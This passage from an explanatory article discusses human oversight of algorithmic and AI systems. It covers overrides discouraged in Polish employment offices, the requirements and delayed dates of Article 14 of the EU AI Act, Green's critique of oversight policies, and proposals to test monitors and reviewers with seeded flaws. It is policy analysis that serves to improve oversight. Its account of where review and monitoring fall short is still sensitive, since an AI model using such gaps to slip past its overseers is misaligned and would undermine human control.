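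Managers can also cause the distortion. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to the European Union report, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. If those managers had audited the process themselves, they would probably have seen the small number of overrides as a good sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers be independent of the team that builds or runs the models, and the European Union report calls for regular external audits.

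### What European law requires

The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.

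The article does not limit how much work an override may take, or require anyone to measure how often reviewers use this power well. A developer could supply a working override button, and the organisation using the system could attach a 12-minute form to it. Whether that would still count as effective oversight is open to argument. The form is part of the context in which reviewers work, and *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

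In one case, the law makes accepting a flag more work than rejecting it. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, before an organisation acts on it, but rejecting the match has no such requirement. This protects people from wrongful identification, but it also makes correct matches harder to act on. Exceptions apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under the law.

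Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed it, the National Law Review reports. The new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A company's internal monitor for coding agents does not obviously belong to either group.

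The delay was partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready by October 2026. The remaining standards could specify how an organisation should show that its oversight works, for example by testing reviewers with seeded cases.

### Rules that certify review without testing it

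*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such policies can do harm. It examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on this oversight and finds that they rarely cite evidence that it works. Most of the research it reviews suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require.

According to Green, the rules then give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and the agency and the software's vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. If reviewers expect to be blamed, rules meant to protect the public may increase the distortion.

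Human reviews can have some value even if Green is right that people can't oversee algorithms reliably. In the face recognition study, even untrained people caught some of the software's wrong matches, and the Dutch security analysts missed fewer attacks when they had a better procedure. How much a review adds depends on the task and the design, so there is good reason to measure it in each case.

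Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if the justification was approved. This is a much higher standard than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to override a system but doesn't require evidence that they do so when they should.

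Private AI companies have no equivalent of this democratic approval. The closest proposal comes from Pistillo and colleagues, who want companies to report to government how many seeded flaws get past their monitors and reviewers. To reveal a cost asymmetry, the reports would also need to include how many flags on harmless seeded cases reviewers upheld. Otherwise, a company whose reviewers upheld every flag would appear to have the best oversight in the industry.
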